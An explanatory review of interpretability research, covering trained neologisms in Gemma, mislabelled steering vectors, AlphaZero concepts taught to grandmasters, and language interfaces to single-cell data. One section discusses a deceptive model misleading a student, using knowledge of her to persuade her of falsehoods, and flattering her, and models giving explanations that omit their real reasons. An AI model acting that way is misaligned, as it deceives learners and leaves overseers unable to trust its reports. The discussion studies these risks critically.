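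The long definitions are also worse than their scores suggest. The definition for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself, but it was an instruction for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. The training answers were ordinary answers with mistakes in them. Both count as wrong, so plug-in evaluation did not distinguish them. Like the reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder, plug-in evaluation shows that a description has roughly the right effect, not that it is true.

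The Gemini model may also have worked out some of the definitions from Gemma's behaviour. When asked to describe flattering responses, Gemma called them "almost robotic" and overly formal, which describes flattery poorly. But some of its other answers flattered the questioner, so a model reading them could easily have recognised the concept. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word for overusing "like", because Gemma's answers used "like" so often.

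### The case of "lack"

Before these experiments, the team had trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma wrote, falsely, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence" and "lack". The team took this for a failure, but then tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer." Gemma's answers shrank from 42.9 sentences on average to 15.8, about two-thirds of the way to the single-sentence training answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it wrote "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

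The word "lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model that had never encountered the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect from their meaning. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that "lack" described the trained word better than "single-sentence", since asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same clipped style.

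The results for other synonyms suggest that not every odd word in that position makes a model terse, since asking for a "record" answer left the length at 42.8 sentences. It is less clear how widely models share the meaning, since Gemma and Gemini both come from Google.

This case shows a problem with building a common vocabulary by asking models for definitions. A person who read that the new word meant "lack" would have expected the wrong behaviour, even though the definition passed a test that most of Gemma's sensible-looking synonyms did badly on. A second model would not have caught the mismatch either, because it responded to the word in the same way. To find out whether a word means the same thing to people and models, researchers also have to test people, for instance by asking them to predict what the model will do when someone uses the word.

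Models can also produce new words of their own. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues prevented Gemma from writing the neologisms it was trained on, but Park and colleagues did not restrict Mistral in this way. When they asked Mistral to describe answers suited to children, it sometimes wrote "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple, and "mutexpoitary". Park and colleagues think these were failed attempts to write the trained word, so they may be errors and not names for concepts.

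### A word for a steering vector

*We're talking past our models* uses a neologism to check what a steering vector represents. The experimenters computed a difference-of-means vector for "evil" in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the vector added, the model gave answers that an AI judge rated 92.89 out of 100 for evil, so by the usual standard the vector worked. They then trained a new word on those steered answers and asked the model what the word meant. The summary of its replies was closer to masochistic existential dread than to evil.

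Because a model's definition might be wrong, they tested this one without using the new word. They prompted the model to be dreadful but not evil and measured how strongly its answers matched the vector. The match was about as strong as for the steered answers, but the evil score was only 18.71. A prompt for "evil but not dreadful" gave a slightly weaker match. So the vector responds to both qualities, though its label names only one. A word trained on answers from a model that had been told to be evil didn't have this problem, which suggests that steering introduced the dread or made it stronger.

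One commenter on the post attributed the dread to the training examples, which they said sounded like a drama student playing a villain. Another doubted that the model's description of the word was faithful and thought the main lesson was how much unintended meaning a steering vector can carry.

The vector for sycophancy had a similar flaw. The model described the corresponding word mainly as warmth, and its synonyms included "smitten" and "head-over-heels". Answers prompted to be warm but not sycophantic still matched the vector strongly, even though their sycophancy score fell from 89.13 to 55.37. A tool built on this vector might therefore flag a kind but honest editor's comments as flattery.

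## Teaching people concepts that a machine has learned

People could say what was wrong with the sycophancy vector because they already had words for flattery and warmth. If a machine uses a concept that people lack, they have no word for it and have to learn the concept first.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, draw what people know and what the machine knows as two overlapping circles, H and M. In chess the overlap is large. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study of DeepMind's chess program, found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was trained only on games against itself.

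Some human knowledge (H) lies outside the machine's knowledge (M). In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, one of the researchers on the 2025 study, gave the example of values that people care about but machines have no vocabulary for. M − H is the machine's knowledge that people lack. The best-known candidate is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

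Schut and colleagues include both wholly new ideas and new ways of combining familiar ones in M − H. They exclude moves that a machine finds only by calculating more than a person can, because that ability cannot be taught.

### Finding a concept that has no name

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning. The search follows promising moves and the likely replies several steps ahead, and compares the resulting lines of play.

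Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network to decide which of its layers to examine. For each set, they counted the independent directions that the activations covered, a number called the rank. At layer 19, where the network's main stack ends, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, in the part that chooses moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The inputs had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's games did not simply contain more varied positions.

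This is only weak evidence for superhuman concepts. Rank counts every independent direction, including those that are useless in chess. The human games also leave out anything the grandmasters considered but did not play.

To find difficult positions, the researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other (by 75 points on Elo, the chess rating scale), and kept the positions where the two favoured different moves. In each of these, AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play and rejected others. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the choice, and that it corresponds to a direction in the activations. If the chosen line contains more of the concept at every step, then

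v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where v is the concept vector, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t steps into the chosen and rejected lines. AlphaZero may also choose a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and in that case the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

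Many vectors can satisfy these inequalities. The method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs, which tends to make most of them zero. Suppose each activation has three numbers. The first two steps of the chosen line give (2, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), and those of the rejected line give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1). Both (1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0) score the chosen line higher at each step, by at least 1. Their total sizes are 1 and 2, so the method picks (1, 0, 0). (A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to demand some minimum gap, which is 1 here.)

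Finding the vector is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can find the best answer without getting stuck on one that is better only than its neighbours. Two lines of play supply few inequalities, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off at later moves. The extra inequalities make it less likely that a vector fits by chance.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint of the study, first tests the method on concepts that people had already labelled. At layer 19, the inequalities held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from a set of strategy puzzles, and 76% for concepts used by Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. For pieces, 10 examples were often enough. Moving AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme also improved its moves on puzzles about that theme, at least for the more accurate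 vectors. The method can therefore recover concepts that people know and AlphaZero uses, so it is reasonable to try it on unknown ones.

### Filtering for what is teachable and new

Many of the vectors are useless for teaching because they apply to only one position or repeat what people already know. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters before showing anything to a person.

The first filter tests whether another program can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected *prototypes*, which are other positions where AlphaZero's chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so it could play chess but probably hadn't learned the concept. They trained the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on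 some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest.

Students trained on prototypes improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. They also improved more on random positions, so they probably learned some general chess skill. Filtering out concepts that students could not learn well enough removed 97.6% of them, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the 20% rule for choosing a student.

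The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers extracted a list of basic directions from the activations for human games, and another from those for AlphaZero's games. They then rebuilt each concept vector from the first k directions in each list:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the novelty is 0.08. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k tested, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

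The novelty filter is easy to pass, because any positive difference is enough, however small, and the vectors came from AlphaZero's games. It also can't show whether some grandmaster already knows the idea.

### The test on four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held world titles, took the test. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In phase 1 they looked for the best move in each puzzle. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's line of play. In phase 3 they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to phase 1 or phase 3.

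The players never saw a name or description for any of the concepts. Schut and colleagues wanted to avoid errors that an explanation in words might introduce, and chess players are used to learning a theme from examples.

| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
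| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts come from the published paper. The preprint gives only percentages, which match the counts for the first three players. For the fourth, it gives 44% after teaching, which fits 7 of 16. The published table has 15 puzzles instead of 16 but still lists the preprint's gain of 6 points, although its counts give 9. Both versions report that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the phase 1 puzzles twice, because the players saw them again in phase 2. Each player saw roughly 24 to 32 different puzzles.

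In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop early in the game. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead, Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The bishop has taken two moves to get there instead of one, but the pawn push has weakened the squares around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

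After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever as it provokes h6". Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness like this, but using it to prepare a slow queen sacrifice is much less familiar. The grandmaster solved none of the four phase 1 puzzles for this concept and two of the four in phase 3. The solution to one of those two was again a quiet bishop move, which forces an enemy rook onto a passive square before White switches to the other side of the board.

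Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, and may have needed more examples. In phase 1, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the king's side, but missed some of the ideas behind it. In phase 3, AlphaZero's move advanced a pawn on the far left of the board. The grandmaster considered and rejected it because Black could hold on to an extra pawn by moving a rook to c5. In AlphaZero's line, Black can do this, but the rook is badly placed there and White keeps pushing the pawn.

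They could not say exactly what either concept was, so they looked for known concepts that tended to be present in the same positions. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English equivalent, through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". The bishop concept was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. A student program trained on one concept did better on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, so the links had some predictive value.

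### Practice, priming or a new concept

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If a rise and a fall had been equally likely, the chance of at least eight of the ten changed concepts improving would have been about 5%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that average and this mix of rises, ties and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real but much less certain than the paper suggests.

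The bigger problem, which Schut acknowledges in her thesis, is that the study never tested the grandmasters on a concept they had not studied, so they may have learned only to look for the kind of move an engine would play. She replies that top players already use engines all the time, and that a general improvement would be valuable too. The second reply is fair but changes the claim, since a player who has learned to think more like an engine has not necessarily learned the concept that a particular vector represents.

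The researchers trained some of their student programs on random positions for comparison, but they didn't run a similar test with the grandmasters. They could show some grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in prototypes and others its moves in random positions, then test both groups on the same new puzzles. Researchers have made this kind of comparison with simpler concepts. In OpenAI's *Interpretable Machine Learning through Teaching*, people who saw examples chosen by a machine teacher guessed a concept such as "red" more often than people who saw random examples.

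A third difficulty is that the study counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In one drawn position, AlphaZero played a pawn move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster called this "Practically definitely a wrong move," objecting that several other moves also drew and gave the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero learned by playing an equally strong opponent, so it had no reason to set problems for a weaker one. Setting such problems is a good example of a concept in H − M. The preprint concedes that another drawn position had many reasonable moves.

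The scoring could also hide some learning. In phase 3, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong. Rating every answer with a strong engine would have dealt with both problems.

Schut reports that people tested only 10% of the concepts the team found, and that the team searched two layers. The four grandmasters in the study are also unlikely to be typical learners. The study gives fair evidence that very strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but it does not show that they learned the concepts the vectors represent.

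### A teacher that adapts to the student

People can learn from superhuman programs without these methods. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence that human Go players have improved since AlphaGo, partly by departing from traditional strategies. But *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's strategy spreads only if people can see that it is better, learn it from one another and pass it on. It gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but has not yet given biologists new intuitions.

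Better teaching might help in such cases. The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero questions, and its lines of play didn't adapt to what each player found difficult. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, by Kim, Hewitt and others, proposes using a language model as the teacher. In *agentic interpretability*, the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over many turns of conversation, and keeps track of what the person knows. This could be as simple as remembering that she has never heard of gravitational waves, or it could be an explicit map of what she understands and where she is confused. She also comes to understand the model better.

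Without a picture of what the person knows, the argument goes, a model has to guess what they need, and can succeed only by luck or by explaining everything at length. Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the *zone of proximal development*, the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. They describe a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play, coin a name for a superhuman concept (as neologism learning does), and set puzzles aimed at that gap. The player could also ask why a different move fails.

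To find out whether the player has learned the concept, a tester would show her new positions, ask whether the concept is present in each, and compare her answers with the machine's. If the machine's answers weren't available, the tester could check whether her chess rating rises.

Ayonrinde proposes a similar idea, *concept enrichment*, which means using an AI's representations to teach people new concepts. It has two forms. In *Pre-Explanation Learning*, the teaching comes before the explanation. For example, someone might study Fourier transforms before reading how the small network from the first section does modular addition. *Mechanistic Socratic Explanation* seems closer to the imagined chess tutor, with the person learning the concept through questions about how the system works. The grandmaster study mostly resembles the first form, though it taught concepts without then explaining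 the program.

### What newer work adds

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a stricter standard for machine teaching. A *weak* learner gets better at prediction as it sees more data, and a *strong* one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An *ultra-strong* learner teaches people its discovery well enough that they perform better than they could have without its help. For a scientific discovery, the best test would be whether scientists can solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before. AlphaZero's lessons might meet this standard, but we can't tell from the grandmaster study because it had no untaught group for comparison.

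Language models can now explain game moves in English, which would make something like the chess tutor easier to build, but their explanations may not teach much. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) introduces an automatic score for explanations of chess moves, based on how well their ideas apply to new positions. Leading language models scored surprisingly badly because they often described surface features of the board instead of ideas a player could reuse.

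Press and Golubev then gave the same models a procedure called BinProp. It compares the lines of play that follow two different moves and looks for properties that appear in one but not the other, much as Schut and colleagues compared chosen and rejected lines. For example, it explains the difference between a pawn move Viswanathan Anand played against Magnus Carlsen in 2019 and the one Stockfish preferred. BinProp nearly tripled the average score compared with simply asking for an explanation, and needed no extra training. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment. Unlike AlphaZero's vectors, these concepts are expressed in words, so a player can read and question them. However, the score measures whether an idea transfers between positions, so a player might still fail to learn a concept that scores well.

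### A teacher that misleads

Agentic interpretability depends on the model's cooperation, as its proponents concede. A deceptive model could withhold information from its student, so they recommend examining a model's internals directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two methods in what they call open-model surgery. Researchers would talk to a model while switching off connections or amplifying activations inside it, and ask it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes that the researchers could observe. This would make lying harder, but a sufficiently capable model might still manage it.

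A model can also mislead unintentionally. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reviews evidence that models' explanations of their decisions sound plausible but sometimes systematically omit the factors that determined those decisions. The paper tries to fix this by training models to describe their own processing accurately. It finds signs that a model has privileged access to its own workings, which reduces the number of training examples it needs. Even so, a student who can't check a plausible explanation can't tell whether it is accurate.

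Giving the machine a detailed model of the student adds another risk. The machine could use information about what she finds convincing to persuade her of something false, or it might tell her what she wants to hear. AlphaZero's lessons avoided this risk because its lines of play did not depend on who was studying them.

Chess also lets a student check a lesson by playing the idea against a strong engine. Suppose the woman's chatbot taught her its concept of a good chapter, and she learned to predict its ratings almost perfectly. She might have discovered that it gives higher ratings to flowery language. She would understand the chatbot better, but she would not learn from the lesson whether flowery chapters are good.

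## Language interfaces to cells

People could learn from AlphaZero only by studying its moves, because nothing in its training connected those moves to English. Cells have no language either, but biologists have named their genes, and those names appear throughout the papers and databases that language models are trained on. A language interface to cells can therefore start from gene names.

When a cell uses a gene, it copies the gene into RNA, and *single-cell RNA sequencing* counts these copies. For one human cell, this produces a list of about 20,000 numbers, one per gene, which serves here as the cell's representation. Nearly all the cells in a body contain the same genes, so a liver cell differs from a nerve cell mostly in which genes are active.

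Asking about cells and directing them are separate problems. To ask about a cell, a biologist gives a language model a question and measurements of the cell. The cell itself is not involved, and sequencing has normally destroyed it by then. To direct cells, she needs a system that turns her sentence into an intervention that acts on them, such as a drug or a force.

### Writing a cell as a list of words

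The simplest way to put the counts into words dates from 2024. Levine, Rizvi and colleagues, in *Cell2Sentence*, sort a cell's genes by activity and write out their names in that order. They first adjust for the total number of RNA molecules counted in the cell:

activity = log₁₀(1 + 10,000 × count / total)

Suppose sequencing finds 2,000 RNA molecules in a natural killer cell, an immune cell that attacks tumours and infected cells. Five of its genes might look like this:

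| Gene | Count | Activity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNLY | 45 | 2.35 | 1 |
| NKG7 | 30 | 2.18 | 2 |
| GZMA | 20 | 2.00 | 3 |
| PRF1 | 12 | 1.79 | 4 |
| KLRD1 | 8 | 1.61 | 5 |

A *cell sentence* represents a cell as a list of gene names, such as "GNLY NKG7 GZMA PRF1 KLRD1". Real cell sentences are much longer and usually include many genes for ribosomes, which build proteins in every cell. Levine and colleagues trained small language models, such as GPT-2, on such lists paired with labels. A user can give a trained model a list and ask for the cell type, or name a cell type and get back a plausible list.

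Sorting discards the amounts, so the sentence would stay the same if the count for GNLY tripled. But activity tends to fall steadily with rank, so a straight line can recover much of that information. For this cell, the best-fitting line is 2.42 − 1.04 × log₁₀(rank), which gives GZMA a value of 1.92 instead of 2.00. On a set of immune cells, Levine and colleagues found that such a line accounted for about 81% of the variation in activity. The list therefore keeps most of the measurement, but, as with the round trip of a natural language autoencoder, this doesn't show that a description based on the list is true.

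One training task paired a cell's gene list with a summary of the study that the cell came from. In a printed example, the model receives a list that starts with MALAT1 and VIM and outputs a statement that the study mapped the cell types of the adult human brain. The statement is a guess about the study, but a user could easily mistake it for a finding about the cell.

C2S-Scale, the larger successor from Yale and Google, comes in sizes from 410 million to 27 billion parameters. *Teaching machines the language of biology* (van Dijk and Perozzi, 2025) gives the example of asking it how a particular T cell, a type of immune cell, will respond to a cancer therapy. Given a cell sentence and a treatment, the model can also predict the cell sentence after treatment. Part of its training rewards answers that are close in meaning to reference answers, whether or not the model derived them from the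 gene list.

Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, report that C2S-Scale surpassed both general-purpose language models and specialised single-cell models. A more independent assessment, *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), calls the approach much more competitive with specialised models such as scGPT, but notes that it needs large curated datasets and expensive multi-stage training.

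### One space for cells and sentences

Cell2Sentence represents a cell as text so that an ordinary language model can process it. CellWhisperer, built by Schaefer, Peneder and colleagues, instead keeps the gene activity as numbers and learns which descriptions match it (*Multimodal learning enables chat-based exploration of single-cell data*, *Nature Biotechnology*, 2025).

The training data were about 1.08 million gene profiles from two public databases. Some were measurements of whole tissue samples and others were averages over groups of similar cells. A language model condensed each profile's notes into a short description, such as the type of tumour and the stage of the disease. One network turns the profile into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and another does the same for the description. Training moves each profile's vector towards the vector for its own description and away from those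 for other descriptions.

Suppose the model represented each cell and phrase with two numbers instead of 2,048, and placed a natural killer cell at (0.8, 0.6), the phrase "natural killer cell" at (0.6, 0.8) and "red blood cell" at (−0.6, 0.8). The cell's dot product is 0.96 with the right phrase and 0 with the wrong one. To search a dataset, a user types any phrase and the program scores every cell against it.

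Schaefer and colleagues adapted Mistral 7B, an open language model, to answer questions about a cell given the cell's vector, much as an Activation Oracle answers questions about activations. They trained it on 106,610 conversations about cells, many of them written by another language model. A biologist can circle a cluster of cells on a map of the data and type "Describe these cells in detail".

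The tests of the scoring part used AUROC, the chance that a random cell of a given type scores higher on that type's name than a random cell of another type. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| What the score had to identify | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20 common cell types from 24 organs | 0.94 |
| All 177 cell types in the same dataset | 0.91 |
| Closely related cell types in the pancreas | 0.89 |
| 229 disease subtypes | 0.82 |
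| Tissue of origin, in the 24-organ dataset | 0.75 |

CellWhisperer was not trained to name cell types, but it did better than a widely used method that looks for known marker genes and about as well as three specialised models with extra training on cell types. With 177 types, its accuracy was lower than the AUROC suggests, because many of the types are nearly alike and the right label can score well without ranking first.

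The evidence for the model's chat ability is more limited. On 200 question-and-answer pairs, the model assigned the answer a higher probability when given the matching gene profile than when given a different one in 90% of comparisons. It sometimes invents details about the donor, such as "T cells from an 85-year-old male", probably because its training descriptions often include such details.

Schaefer and colleagues also compared a CellWhisperer chat session with conventional analysis on cells from inflamed and healthy colons. Both found a group of stem cells, and the conventional analysis took 400 lines of code and five specialised programs. The researchers say the two analyses also agreed about inflammation, but they report that the stem-cell score was higher in tissue without inflammation with CellWhisperer, and higher in inflamed tissue with the conventional method. One of these may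 be a writing error. Either way, their advice to use the chat to form hypotheses and to confirm important results by other means seems right.

### Whether the answer depends on the cell

Once a language model has identified a cell as a natural killer cell, it can answer many questions about such cells from background knowledge, without using any more data from this one. That is fine when a user asks what KLRD1 does in natural killer cells, because the question is about biology in general. When she asks how her patient's cells differ from other people's, an answer from the literature would be misleading but just as fluent. Decoders of activations have the same weakness when they answer from background knowledge.

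In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) tested six systems by changing the biological data, keeping the question the same, and measuring whether performance fell. The two cell systems did fairly well. C2S-Scale's 27-billion-parameter version identified cell types with an average accuracy of 0.446 across five collections of cells. Shuffling the order of the genes lowered this to 0.351. Removing the genes unusually active in a cell's type lowered it to 0.127, while removing equally active genes that don't distinguish the type left it at 0.446. So the model relies on the genes a biologist would look at, although it was right less than half the time.

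In another test, Fang and colleagues put a cell's gene list in the prompt next to a description of a different cell type. C2S-Scale's answer followed the gene list in 93.7% of cases. When they gave CellWhisperer its own vector for one cell and a list of another cell's top 1,000 genes, its answer followed the vector in 96.1% of cases.

BioReason, a system that predicts disease from DNA, did much worse. It receives a representation of the DNA sequence along with text about the gene and its pathways. Its accuracy was 0.847 whether the DNA was real or shuffled. When the DNA came from one case and the text from another, its prediction followed the text 97.9% of the time. The DNA representations did contain useful information, since a simple probe could predict the disease from them, but the system had learned to rely on the text. In all 145 test cases, one version's reasoning described the mutation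 as a change from T to C, with both real and shuffled DNA.

A high benchmark score would not have shown whether BioReason relied on its DNA input. Accuracy varied with training across 42 versions of the model, but the more accurate versions did not consistently gain more from real DNA over shuffled DNA. The C2S-Scale results are more encouraging because the larger model was both more accurate and more dependent on the informative genes.

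The model's explanations are less reliable than its labels. Fang and colleagues prompted the 27-billion-parameter model to list the genes that supported its answers. It typically listed more than 60, and in every collection most were ribosomal genes, which are of little use for identifying a cell's type. The first five genes were more informative, but when the model gave the wrong cell type, the early ones could include markers of that type. Asking for the explanation also lowered accuracy from 0.45 to 0.41.

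These tests all concern cell types, the easiest thing to check, and nobody has run them on open questions like the one about cancer therapy. A user can do a rough version by asking the same question about a different group of cells. Schaefer and colleagues searched for structural cells with immune functions, selected clusters that scored highly, and then asked CellWhisperer what the relevance of "these immune functions" might be. The question assumes that the cells have immune functions, so a coherent reply is weak evidence that they do. The researchers got better evidence by confirming in the gene data that the genes CellWhisperer mentioned were active in those cells.

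### Predictions tested on living cells

A stricter check is to ask the model for a prediction that isn't in the literature and then test it. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes such a test of C2S-Scale. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display few *antigens*, the fragments of protein that immune cells inspect. Interferon, a signalling protein, can increase this display, but a low dose may not be enough. The team wanted a drug that would increase the display only where some interferon was already present.

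The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs on patient samples with low interferon signalling and on isolated cell lines with no immune context. It predicted that silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2, would have a strong effect on antigen display in the patient samples and little or none in the cell lines. In laboratory tests on a type of human cell absent from the training data, silmitasertib alone did not change antigen display, low-dose interferon alone had a modest effect, and the two together increased antigen display by roughly 50%.

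The silmitasertib result is good evidence that the system can make a correct prediction that wasn't copied from a paper, because Azizi and Perozzi found no earlier report that the drug enhances antigen display. It is weaker evidence of how often the system is right. Between 10 and 30% of the drugs it highlighted already had known links to the effect, and the account describes a laboratory test of only one of the others. That test also used cells in a dish, so the result may not hold in patients.

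In 2026, Google's *CellGemma* introduced a successor to C2S-Scale that is about one-sixth the size and was trained on more than 564 million cell states. It still uses cell sentences but is further from ordinary language. C2S-Scale's vocabulary split gene names into pieces, whereas CellGemma has a dedicated token for each of nearly 20,000 genes. To predict the effect of a new drug, CellGemma also takes the drug's molecular structure as input, and it outputs only the genes whose response differs from the average response.

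That last choice helps with the problem of general knowledge, where a model could score well by learning how cells usually react and ignoring the cell it was given. Always predicting the average recovers 33% of the signal that any model could recover, according to La Nación's *Google DeepMind lanza CellGemma, una IA que simula células humanas*, and CellGemma recovers 49%. It was the only model in the study to beat the average on all 32 evaluations. By this measure, knowing the typical response could still account for most of CellGemma's score, but not for the 16 percentage points above the average.

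Researchers then used CellGemma to look for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can target. Several of the suggested drugs worked. After drug treatment, immune cells eliminated tumour cells that they could not clear without it. Google doesn't say how many of the suggestions failed.

### Steering simulated cells with a sentence

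In these experiments, people had a goal, the model suggested a drug, and people applied it. A more direct interface would turn a sentence stating the goal into an intervention. Le, Erikson and colleagues (2025) built one for simulated cells and described it in *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice*.

The cells are 100 discs in a square box. They push each other away when they get too close, and otherwise go where an outside force takes them. A *prompt-to-intervention* model, which is a small neural network, receives an embedding of the prompt and produces a grid of arrows, each giving the force in one region of the box. For a 2 × 2 grid, the arrows for "cluster" might be:

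| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The first number is the push to the right and the second the push upwards, so every arrow points at the centre. The program blends neighbouring arrows to get the force at each point, and they cancel at the centre. Reversing every sign would drive the cells into the four corners. The cells receive only the forces, not the prompt.

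Ordinary training can't pass corrections back through the simulation, so Le and colleagues evolved the network instead. In the simplest version, the program adds random noise to the network's weights, runs the simulation, and keeps the new weights if the result is at least as good. To evaluate the result, a vision-language model labeled a graph of the average distance between cells with one word, "clustering" or "scattering". This worked, but cells can get closer on average while forming several separate clumps, so the team had the model evaluate a picture of the final positions as well. The simple method then produced a single cluster with small grids but struggled with a 5 × 5 grid, where a larger evolving population did better.

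The earlier system accepted only one-word commands and failed on prompts it had not been trained on. *ZapGPT* (Le, Erickson and colleagues, 2025) was designed to accept whole sentences. It replaced the text encoder, because the old one gave opposite instructions almost the same embedding. It also replaced the one-word verdict with a rating from a second model, which is given a picture of the cells' final positions and the original sentence and rates from 0 to 1 how well they match. Evolution favours networks that get higher ratings.

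They trained the network on a single sentence, "form a cluster", and then tried eight new ones, with 30 simulations each.

| New sentence | Average rating | Distance between cells |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble the cells | 0.897 | Fell |
| Bring all agents into a cluster | 0.673 | Fell |
| Can you organize the objects into one cluster | 0.950 | Fell |
| Clustering | 0.920 | Fell |
| Could the objects be scattered away | 0.937 | Rose |
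| Drift apart from one another | 0.927 | No significant rise |
| Scatter apart | 0.692 | Rose |
| Scattering | 0.767 | Rose |

Measured by distance, the cells followed seven of the eight instructions. The ratings are harder to trust. The one instruction that failed was rated 0.927, well above "Bring all agents into a cluster", which succeeded. Le and colleagues had warned in the first paper that a language-based scorer might reward the wrong behaviour. They tested whether the ratings were above 0.5, but a model that tends to give high ratings would pass that test whatever the cells did. Showing the scorer the same pictures with the opposite instruction and measuring how far the rating drops would be more informative.

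The four clustering results are plausible cases of generalisation, since sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings and so produce similar forces. The scattering results are more puzzling. Evolution never selected for the network's response to sentences about scattering, so that response is a by-product. Le and colleagues suggest that the network learned an abstract link between language and movement, but they do not claim real understanding. Alternatively, an unfamiliar embedding may simply produce an unfamiliar field, and a field that pushes cells towards several edges of the box increases the distance between them. Testing sentences unrelated to movement would help distinguish these explanations.

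### From discs to tissue

The general loop could also be used with living cells: translate a sentence into an intervention, observe the result, score it against the sentence, and adjust the translator. Le and colleagues suggest using it to schedule the release of drugs or chemical signals in a bioreactor, a vessel for growing cells. Levin's research on how electrical signals between cells shape tissues is another possible route, and may be why the system has "Zap" in its name.

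The evolved network itself would not transfer to real cells. It has learned to push discs, and nothing in the simulation corresponds to genes, signals between cells, growth or death. A real cell's response to an intervention also depends on the cell's state, and CellGemma tries to predict that response.

Evolution also requires many trials. The later system tries 20 networks in each of 50 generations, so one training run needs about 1,000 simulations. With living tissue, each simulation would be a separate culture. A good predictive model of cells could replace most of these cultures, but evolution would then select interventions that only seem to work because of the model's errors as readily as ones that do work.

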